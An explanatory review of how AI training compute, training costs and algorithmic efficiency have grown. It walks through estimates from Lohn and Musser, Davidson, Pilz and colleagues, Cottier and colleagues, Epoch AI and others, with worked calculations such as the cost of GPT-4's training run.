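OpenAI reported in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, calculated when this trend would become too expensive for anyone to sustain. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. One petaFLOPS-day would take 57 hours on a TPU v3, one of Google's AI chips, running at full speed, and would cost about $450. At that price, GPT-3's 3,640 petaFLOPS-days would have cost about $1.65 million. They thought $4.6 million was more realistic, because no chip runs at full speed the whole time.

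By the end of 2021, the trend line called for a model of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. From there the cost only had to keep doubling:

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend line |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion, as much as finding the Higgs boson |
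| June 2026 | More than the annual GDP of the United States |

Cheaper chips would have made little difference to when the cost passes US GDP. Compute on the trend line doubles 16 times between the end of 2021 and June 2026. If computing per dollar doubled every four years, it would double about once in that period, which would move the date from June to November 2026. Doubling every two years would move it to May 2027.

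Lohn and Musser found that the supply of chips was a second limit. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year, which they considered an overestimate. By December 2025, a single model on the trend line would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Ten times as many chips would have delayed that point by a year.

No training run in June 2026 cost anything close to US GDP, and Lohn and Musser had not expected one to. They used the date to argue that the trend had to break within two or three years, and they suspected it already had. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the 20,000 petaFLOPS-days the trend line predicted for its release date, although elsewhere in the paper they described the trend as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3.

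The projected date was wrong mainly because the assumed doubling time was too short. Two Epoch AI papers give slower growth. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found that compute had grown more slowly than OpenAI reported, and *Projecting compute trends* gives a doubling time of six months since the start of deep learning. If the largest run's compute doubles every six months from GPT-3, which cost $1.65 million, its cost would reach US GDP in about 2032 at constant computing prices. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the date is about 2035. Replacing 3.4 months with six, and starting from GPT-3 itself instead of the trend line, moves the date back by six years, while the most optimistic assumption about prices had moved it by less than one year.

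They were right that the old pace could not last, but they went too far in concluding that future progress would depend far more on better algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. Training compute has since grown about fivefold a year. Their own figures were compatible with such growth. They calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters, almost 600 times as many as GPT-3, would cost just over $2 billion and occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year, or 0.2% of the yearly supply.

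Lohn and Musser wrote that the difficulty of making so many chips work together was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and a single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG took up 280. The chips have to pass results to each other, and at a large enough scale this traffic slows the whole run. The growth in training compute since then suggests that developers found ways around the problem.

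### Davidson's model: growth that depends on investment

Tom Davidson, who like Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, presented a model of AI progress in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023). He built it to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. According to the summary that Open Philanthropy published, the core of the model multiplies the familiar three factors: dollars, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, which Davidson calls "software". The pace at which hardware and algorithms improve depends on research budgets, and it rises further when AI can do part of the research, whereas Cotra's forecast kept that pace fixed.

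He states growth rates as continuous rates, which can simply be added. A continuous rate of 97% does not mean that a quantity grows by 97% in a year, but that it is multiplied by e^0.97, or about 2.6. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives these central estimates for the period after what Davidson calls "wake up", the point at which companies and governments recognise how much advanced AI could be worth. The factors and shares follow from his rates:

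| Term | Rate at first | Growth in a year | Share | Rate later | Growth in a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 97% | 2.6× | 63% | 22% | 1.2× | 16% |
| Operations per dollar | 25% | 1.3× | 16% | up to 88% | 2.4× | 62% |
| Software | 31% | 1.4× | 20% | 31% | 1.4× | 22% |
| Effective compute | 153% | 4.6× | 100% | 141% | 4.1× | 100% |

**Dollars.** Davidson split this term into the world's total spending on AI computing and the fraction of it that goes into the largest run. He guessed that total spending could grow at 22%, limited by how fast manufacturers can make chips. To estimate this rate, he looked at the growth of the chip maker TSMC, munitions production in the Second World War and how long a chip factory takes to build. Growth in the fraction adds another 75% at first. (Elsewhere in the report he has the fraction growing tenfold every two years, a rate of about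 110%.) The fraction can't grow for long, because he thought one training run could use at most about 10% of the world's computing capacity. After it reaches that limit, spending on the largest run grows at only 22%.

**Operations per dollar.** Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research brings about five doublings of computing per dollar. That cumulative total had recently grown at about 5% a year, which gives the 25% in the table. If annual research spending began to grow at 17%, hardware would eventually improve at 85% a year or slightly more. But the cumulative total responds slowly, and its growth would only just have passed 10% after eight years. The right-hand side of the table therefore describes a distant state. In the nearer term, according to the summary, effective compute grows fivefold a year at first and then about 2.5-fold.

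**Software.** Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so with spending growing at 25%, efficiency grows at 31%. Davidson kept Cotra's cautious approach. He noted that most measurements in particular fields showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, but assumed a historical doubling time of 2.5 years for the most general systems. A faster rate would have brought his dates forward by two to five years.

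Davidson described the numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", but the model shows which guesses matter. He thought that full automation would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. In a simple version where AI does no research, closing that gap takes about eight years. With his best guesses for every input, including AI's contribution to research, it takes about five years, and the median over many simulations with varied inputs is three. Crox later reran the model with Epoch AI's growth rates.

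Algorithmic efficiency has so far grown faster than either he or Cotra assumed. Spending has also grown faster than he assumed. He expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion, but at 3.5× a year from GPT-4's $40 million, the largest run would reach that figure around the end of 2026.

### What cheaper performance means for leaders and followers

Pilz and colleagues combined better chips and better algorithms into one factor, which they called compute investment efficiency and defined as the performance that a dollar buys. They grouped the two because better chips and published algorithms are available to everyone who can pay for a training run, while a developer's budget is available only to that developer.

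They cite a doubling of hardware price-performance every two years and a halving of the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of 3.6 each year, or about 160 over four years. Actual prices fell by a similar amount. Training a network to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. They had only one comparison for language models. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

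Rising efficiency has two effects at once. A fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys better performance, including for the developer with the largest budget (the performance effect). Followers therefore reach the leader's old position, but by then the leader has moved on. How far behind they are depends on the ratio of the budgets:

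> lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly growth in efficiency)

If efficiency improves 3.6× a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is 1.8 years behind, and one with a hundredth is 3.6 years behind. If the leader triples its spending every year and the follower's budget stays the same, the lag grows by about ten months a year. Pilz and colleagues observe that the largest investors have raised their spending faster than everyone else. These investors may also keep their best algorithms secret, in which case their efficiency improves faster too.

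Followers also benefit when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now improves accuracy very little. If a leader publishes its model's parameters, others can skip the cost of training. But a small lead can still be worth a lot where models compete directly, as in financial trading.

Pilz and colleagues were most concerned with dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems or helping to design biological weapons. If these capabilities need high performance, they will appear first at the few companies with the largest budgets, then spread as costs fall. A report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, also expects rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier while capabilities spread quickly behind them. Pilz and colleagues recommended that governments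 oversee the largest investors and require them to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. Everyone else would then have time to prepare before the capabilities spread, for example by using the leading models to find and repair security flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They warned that this may not work in biology, where attack could be much easier than defence even if the defenders have the better model.

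## 2024: What frontier training runs cost and where their compute came from

Cottier's 2023 report estimated that training costs grew 3.1× a year across all systems and 1.6× a year for the largest. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues from Epoch AI and Stanford University priced the chips used in each run instead of converting compute into dollars with a general hardware trend, as the 2023 report had. They collected 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of chip and used them to estimate the cost of 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each model was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released.

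### The cost of GPT-4, step by step

OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4's training. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, which reposts figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, the run used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the same duration for the run.

**Chip, server and network.** An A100 chip cost $15,000 in 2020. It runs in a server that also contains ordinary processors, memory and connections, and an eight-chip A100 server sold for 1.66 times the price of eight separate chips. The equipment that links servers into a cluster makes up about 19% of the total hardware cost, so including it multiplies the server price by 1 ÷ 0.81, or 1.23.

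Cottier and colleagues depreciate hardware by a factor of 1.38 a year. They count the A100's age from 90 days after it went on sale in May 2020, to allow for delivery. GPT-4's training run began around May 2022 and finished that August. At the start of the run, its chips were about 1.75 years old and worth 57% of their purchase price.

**Training time.** At 32% of the chips' starting value for a full year of use, a run of 95 days uses up 8.4%.

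**Energy.** The formula multiplies the server's rated power by the average fraction of it that the chips draw (75% for GPUs), by 1.1 to cover cooling and power distribution, by the number of hours and by the price of electricity.

The table shows this calculation for a 95-day run. The rated power of 0.8 kilowatts per chip and the electricity price of 8 cents are round figures chosen for the example. The other inputs come from the paper and the reports about the run.

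| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One chip with its part of the server and network | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| The whole cluster | $30,600 × 25,000 | $766 million |
| Value per chip when training starts | $30,600 × 0.57 | $17,400 |
| Chip-hours | 25,000 × 95 × 24 | 57 million |
| Amortised hardware | $17,400 × (57 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 | $36.5 million |
| Energy | 57 million × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.1 × $0.08 | $3 million |
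| Total | | $39.5 million |

This agrees with the published estimates of $40 million for the run and $800 million for the hardware. The run cost much less than the hardware because the chips had already lost 43% of their value when training began, and the run used up only a twelfth of their remaining value.

The result depends heavily on the depreciation rule. With the two-year lifetime from Cottier's 2023 report, 95 days would cost 13% of the purchase price, or about $100 million. Even with the rule fixed, Cottier and colleagues think the true cost of a run on GPUs could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times their estimate, which for GPT-4 means $12 million to $160 million. Most of this uncertainty comes from the number of chip-hours, which they know only to within a factor of three.

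### What renting the chips would have cost

A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by a rental price. Cottier and colleagues generally used the list price for a three-year commitment, because custom quotes from cloud companies suggested that large customers pay about that much even for shorter periods. The rental method gives costs about twice as high on average, which is expected because rental prices include the cloud company's profit.

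The estimated cost of training GPT-4 depends on the assumed price per chip-hour. *GPT-4 Tokens* assumes $1 and estimates $63 million. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* reports that a survey of start-ups and larger companies put the usual price nearer $1.50. At that price, 57 million chip-hours would cost about $86 million.

These methods can be checked against actual costs for very few runs. Meta recorded a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, to train OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3. The rental method gives $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. The budget for BLOOM, another open model of the same size, implies a cost of about $1.2 million for the final run, compared with $2 million under the rental method and $0.8 million under the amortised method. The amortised figures may therefore be lower than what developers pay, particularly when they rent.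 If they are too low by a similar factor every year, the growth rate is still right.

### From the final run to the whole project

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. In the discussion of *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, Epoch AI's best guess was that his figure covers more than the amortised compute cost of the final training run.

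The development costs in the 2024 paper fit that reading. Cottier and colleagues estimated them for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning raise the compute for a model to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4 this brings the amortised hardware cost to $90 million. Salaries come on top:

| Part of development cost | With staff equity | Without equity |
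|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

If hardware was 47–64% of the total, GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop. The staff figures are rough estimates based on the number of people each paper credits, an assumption that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the model, and median compensation of $330,000 a year. Gemini Ultra's 49% staff share is probably too high, because Google credited 941 people, compared with 284 for GPT-4.

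Staff made up a similar fraction of the cost of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Hardware cost rose more than 20-fold between the two models, so spending on staff must have risen by a similar factor. The multiplier of 2.2 now looks low for a large company as a whole. In Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024, all research compute cost about ten times as much as final runs, though that includes research that led to no released model.

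### Growth of 2.4× a year, and the billion-dollar run

The amortised cost of frontier runs, including energy, grew 2.4× a year from 2016. Other ways of measuring cost give nearly the same rate, but leaving out Google's chips changes it:

| Measure of cost | Models | Growth in a year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4× (2.0–2.9) |
| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5× (2.1–3.1) |
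| Purchase price of the hardware | 40 | 2.5× (2.1–3.0) |
| Amortised, without models trained on Google's chips | 22 | 3.0× (2.4–3.7) |

Google does not sell its TPUs, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from the price of a GPU with similar performance, then took the geometric mean. The result is about $5,000 per chip for each of the first four generations. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate from 2.4× to 3.0×, so the rate depends a good deal on this estimate. The trend line also fits the remaining models better.

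If costs grow 2.4× a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the most expensive publicly announced training run would cost about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year, but public estimates do not show a 2024 run that expensive. Epoch AI assumed that one large OpenAI run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million.

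Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $500 million to train. The 2.4× trend would have reached only about $300 million by then, so the forecast seems to have been somewhat too cautious, as the growth rate excluding TPUs would have suggested. If costs grew 3.0× a year from GPT-4, the first billion-dollar training run would come in early 2026.

### Compute growth of 4× to 5× a year

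In the same year, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán updated Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute, with three times as many models as in 2022. They recommended 4× to 5× a year as the best summary, because most ways of choosing the models led there:

| Models | Period | Growth in a year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) |
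| Frontier models after the slowdown | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3× (2.5–10.2) |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9× (3.8–6.1) |

The training compute of language models grew much faster, at 9.5× a year from June 2017, but from a small base. Growth slowed to about 5× a year after the largest language models caught up with the rest of the frontier in mid-2020.

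Sevilla and Roldán also checked these rates against later models. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4× a year would bring the largest training run to 1 × 10²⁵ operations by GPT-4's release and 4 × 10²⁵ by Gemini Ultra's in December 2023. Growth of 5× a year would bring it to 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. The estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall between these projections. This is a fair test of the range, but because both estimates are uncertain, it is a weak test of any single rate.

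### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI looked for the physical sources of this growth by fitting separate trends to the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip for 63 frontier models released since 2018. The ranges below span the 10th to 90th percentiles.

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Range | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
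| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Training compute, measured separately | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | |

Multiplying the three rates gives 3.65×, less than 4.17×. The shortfall comes from missing data. A developer may disclose the kind of chip but not the number, or the number but not the length of the run, so each trend is fitted to a different set of models. When Epoch AI used only the models for which it knew all three quantities, multiplied the quantities for each model and fitted a trend to the results, it found growth of 4.27×, well within the margin of error of 4.17×. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its chips and training time.

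Epoch AI left utilisation out of the breakdown because the data were poor and the effect was small. Only 22 models had usable figures, and their utilisation rose 1.1× a year (interval 1.0× to 1.2×), which would account for about 7% of the growth in compute. Including utilisation would also bring the product of the separate rates up to 4.0×, but the models with complete data show no shortfall to make up.

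The order of the three factors is fairly secure, but their sizes depend on the models chosen. If the sample is the five largest models at any time instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. Estimates of growth in training time vary even more. Cottier and colleagues cite 1.2× a year for notable models, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses 1.4× for the ten largest between 2019 and 2025. At either rate, training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely.

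Together, more chips and longer runs account for 73% of this growth in compute, all of it spending on chip-hours. The remaining 27% is not a measure of cheaper computing, because a faster chip can also be a more expensive one. Cottier and colleagues' price list shows how far the two can differ for Nvidia's data-centre chips:

| Chip | Released | Price | Operations per second | Operations per second per dollar |
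|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | $5,000 | 8 trillion (32-bit) | 1.6 billion |
| P100 | 2016 | $5,699 | 19 trillion (16-bit) | 3.3 billion |
| V100 | 2018 | $11,458 | 125 trillion (16-bit) | 10.9 billion |
| A100 | 2020 | $15,000 | 312 trillion (16-bit) | 20.8 billion |

The A100 is 16 times as fast as the P100 but costs 2.6 times as much, so a dollar buys about six times the speed. Buyers also pay for more than peak speed. *Report on Frontier Model Training* notes that Nvidia's best gaming chip had more processing power for machine learning than the A100 at a tenth of the price, and attributes the high price of data-centre chips largely to their memory and connections.

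### The missing factor: 1.75× or 1.4×?

If compute grew 4.2× a year and cost grew 2.4×, price-performance must have grown 1.75×. Epoch AI's data on chip prices show growth of only 1.39× a year, a doubling every 2.1 years. Spending accounts for 61% of the growth in compute if cost grew 2.4× a year, but 77% if price-performance grew 1.39×.

The decomposition makes the higher figure harder to believe. Chip-hours grew 1.69 × 1.53 = 2.6× a year. If the cost of a run grew only 2.4× a year, the cost of a chip-hour must have fallen by about 7% a year while each new generation of Nvidia's chips was more expensive than the last.

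Some of the gap could be chance. If the errors in the two growth rates were independent, the 90% interval for their ratio would run from about 1.4× to 2.2×, which just reaches the value from the chip data. But there are also specific reasons to expect a gap.

The 4.2× compute growth rate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, while the cost data include them. Expensive early outliers like these flatten a trend line, as they did in Cottier's 2023 sample. When Sevilla and Roldán included the two models, compute growth since 2018 fell to 3.3×. Dividing that by the 2.4× growth in cost gives 1.4×, almost exactly the chip trend.

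Epoch AI lists compute and cost side by side, which also allows the comparison within a single set of models. A trend line through the 51 entries up to the end of 2023 gives the familiar cost growth of 2.4× a year. Without the five entries for game-playing systems, cost grows 2.8× a year, compute 4.4× and operations per dollar about 1.6×. The table's compute for AlphaGo Zero is about 250 times lower than in the earlier analyses, probably because it leaves out the simulated games, so its operations per dollar mean little. All these rates are approximate because the table rounds costs to one significant figure and a few of the costs look far too low.

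Google's TPUs also affect the comparison. By these estimates Gemini Ultra got about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar and GPT-4 about 5 × 10¹⁷. Some of that threefold difference reflects newer chips, but some of it exists because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while OpenAI's hardware carried Nvidia's profit margin. Three well-known models trained on Nvidia's chips show steadier progress:

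| Model | Released | Training compute | Cost (2023 dollars) | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ |

From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, operations per dollar grew about 1.5× a year.

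The trend of 1.39× a year counts 32-bit operations, so it misses the move to 16-bit numbers. Chips with special units for multiplying 16-bit numbers are, on average, about eight times as fast at 16-bit operations as at 32-bit ones. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes an eightfold gain over ten years to lower-precision formats, which is 1.23× a year. Multiplying this by 1.39× gives 1.71× a year, nearly all of the missing factor.

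The gain was uneven over the decade. Speed per dollar grew about 1.8× a year between the K80 and the V100, during the switch to 16-bit numbers, but less than 1.4× a year between the V100 and the A100, which both use 16-bit numbers. This explanation therefore works well for a cost series that begins in 2016, but much less well for the years after 2019. It also fits another result in Epoch AI's decomposition, where starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4× to 1.6×.

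The chip data also leave out utilisation. If it grew 1.1× a year, including it would raise the 1.39× figure to 1.53×. The evidence for that growth is weak, and GPT-4 is a poor example of it. *GPT-4 Tokens* puts the model's utilisation at 32–36% and attributes this low rate to many failures that forced the run to restart from saved copies.

Inflation isn't a factor, because the costs and the chip prices are both in constant dollars. Uncorrected inflation of 4% a year would have moved the ratio only from 1.75× to about 1.7× or 1.8×.

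**Amortisation.** The depreciation rule affects the estimated cost of a run much more than the trend. Cottier and colleagues varied the depreciation rate from 1.26× to 1.51× a year, which lowered the estimates by 15% or raised them by 10% but left their growth rate essentially unchanged. Changing the dates when developers received the hardware and started training didn't affect the growth rate either. Estimates based on rental prices don't depend on the depreciation rule, and with their growth rate of 2.5×, the missing factor is still about 1.7×.

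Number formats and mismatched samples could each explain nearly all of the gap, so they cannot both apply in full. The best evidence on their relative weight comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which avoids the sampling problem by taking speed and cost from the same machines. Between 2019 and 2025, the 16-bit performance of the ten leading machines grew 2.5× a year and their hardware cost grew 1.9× a year, so performance per dollar grew only 1.3× a year. That suggests the fast gains from number formats were mostly over by 2019, and that mismatched samples account for more of the gap in later years.

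The same data support a higher figure for spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives two reasons why hardware cost grew by only 1.9× while the cost of training runs grew by 2.4×: runs were getting longer, and research staff made up a growing share of the cost. Staff cannot explain the gap, because the 2.4× covers only hardware and energy. Longer runs more than explain it, since 1.9× growth in hardware cost times 1.4× growth in run length gives 2.7×.

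In most of these results, price-performance grew 1.4× to 1.6× a year, which would mean that spending on frontier runs grew 2.6× to 3.0× a year. That is above the headline estimate of 2.4×, but inside its interval or just outside it, and spending would account for 67–77% of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI now reports even faster growth in training costs, at 3.5× a year, alongside compute growth of 5×.

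## 2024 to 2026: Estimates of algorithmic efficiency in language models

Most measurements of algorithmic efficiency before 2024 came from image recognition. The first large study of language models found that efficiency improved about 3× a year. This became the standard figure, but later work has made it look much less certain. Estimates from newer models range from 3× to 60×. Experiments also suggest that much of the measured gain came from larger training runs and better data, and less from a steady supply of new algorithms.

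### 231 models and a halving time of eight months

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied to text the approach that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for images. They gathered results for more than 400 language models, including 25 that they tested themselves. For 231 of these, they had all the data needed for the analysis: publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data and loss on a standard collection of text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

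They started from a scaling law in which loss is the sum of two errors, one from having too few parameters (N) and one from having too little training data (D). They then let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

> loss = A ÷ (N × e^(a × years))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(b × years))^β

The constants A, B, a, b, α and β come from the fit to the data. If a is 0.5, a model published one year later behaves as if it had e^0.5 (about 1.65) times as many parameters. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e^(a + b) each year.

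In the preferred version of the equation, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means algorithmic efficiency grew 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions. The ten that best predicted results left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, or growth of 2.9× a year. According to Epoch AI, a later recalculation with updated data kept the central figure but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

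At this rate, algorithmic efficiency grew 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while training compute grew about a million-fold. On those figures, algorithms account for 42% of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues attribute a smaller share of the improvement in the models' predictions to algorithms, 5–40%, using Shapley values as Erdil and Besiroglu had. The share is 19% between a 2012 network and GPT-3, and 13% between a 2018 Transformer and Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021.

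The 22,000-fold gain is extrapolated from a trend line, not observed directly. No newer model in the dataset matches an older one with even 10,000 times less compute. Such a pair would be surprising, because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to make a saving that large possible. The trend line assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried equations without that assumption, in which α and β change over time. These fitted almost as well, so we can't tell from the 231 models whether the assumption is right.

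### If some developers have better methods than others

The equation also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), Whitfill objects that developers differ, and that they decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. This can bias the result in either direction:

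- Developers with the best methods may also have the most data. The fit then credits the data with some of what the methods achieved, and underestimates algorithmic progress.
- A developer with better methods may be able to release the leading model without using much data. The fit then gives data too little credit and overestimates algorithmic progress.

Whitfill gauged how large the bias might be by looking at β, the exponent for data. Experiments that keep the method fixed and vary only the scale give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so if 0.37 is right, the fit overstates the rate about ninefold on a log scale. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would reduce it from 3× a year to 1.13×.

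Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. It covers only the data half of the equation, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. But the problem is serious even if the factor of nine is wrong. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45% a year, but a moderate correlation between data and method quality shifted the estimate to 16.5% or 93%, depending on the correlation's direction. Anson Ho later wrote for Epoch AI that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

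### Estimates from newer models

Later studies measure what models can do instead of how well they predict text, and most include at least some of the gains from post-training. One method is to fit an equation relating capability, compute and time, as in 2024. The other is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and draw a line through those models. The slope shows how fast the compute requirement falls. The second method assumes less about how compute relates to capability, but each line depends on a handful of models.

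Models soon reach nearly perfect scores on most benchmarks, so no single benchmark covers many years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared small and large models from the same family, which share their data and methods. In three generations of Meta's Llama models, capability rose on average by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the increase in compute. At the frontier, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 a year. Getting one year's rise from compute alone would have taken e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

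The central estimate is 6× a year, but it depends heavily on the 0.168 figure. Llama 2 alone gives 4× and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, and the intervals for the three families together run from 1× to 50×. When Ho and colleagues measured the effect of compute across all models instead of within families, the estimate fell to about 3×. They expected this estimate to be too low. Newer models tend to be both larger and better designed, so a comparison across all models attributes some of the gains from better design to compute.

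The same paper also uses the method of drawing lines. Across ten ranges of capability, the compute requirement fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. This method can fail when applied to some pairs of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

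METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, and found that models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. At that rate, effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) must have grown about 14-fold a year to produce METR's trend. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves about 3.5× a year for algorithms, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×.

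The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher drew trend lines through models released from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. The median line falls 16× a year, and an average weighted by how much Scher trusted each line gives 57×. The individual lines range from 2× to almost 30,000×, and the steepest covers less than seven months.

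A critic in the post's comments suspected that a few inefficient models trained with enormous amounts of compute explained the result. Scher removed Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 and reran the analysis. The median stayed at 16×, and the weighted average fell to 44×. The critic withdrew that claim but still thought the method overestimated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and newer models often use more compute when they answer.

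Scher calls this kind of progress catch-up and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier. Catch-up is how quickly others can match an existing model with less compute. It is probably faster than frontier progress, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's output. It is the right measure of how capabilities spread, which concerned Pilz and colleagues, but not of how fast effective compute grows at the frontier. Scher's figures therefore don't mean that the leading developers became 16 or 60 times more efficient each year.

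In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI and gave a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This guess is meant to count all training compute, including post-training. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, gained about as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. But there is too little public data on post-training compute to calculate a yearly trend.

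| Estimate | Method | Growth in a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Fitted equation | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted equation | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Lines | 10× | 2–400× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted equation | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| MIRI, 2025 (catch-up) | Lines | 16× or 57× | 2–30,000× |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× |

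Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, some show the spread between separate lines or model families, and the last is a personal judgement, so they aren't equivalent. Several estimates rely on Epoch AI's compute figures and on the Llama models, so the table has fewer independent estimates than rows. All the estimates show efficiency growing several-fold a year, but they don't establish a reliable number.

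One comparison supports the lower end. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Based on the usual relation between compute and MMLU scores, the improvement is equivalent to a 2× to 5× gain in algorithmic efficiency per year.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

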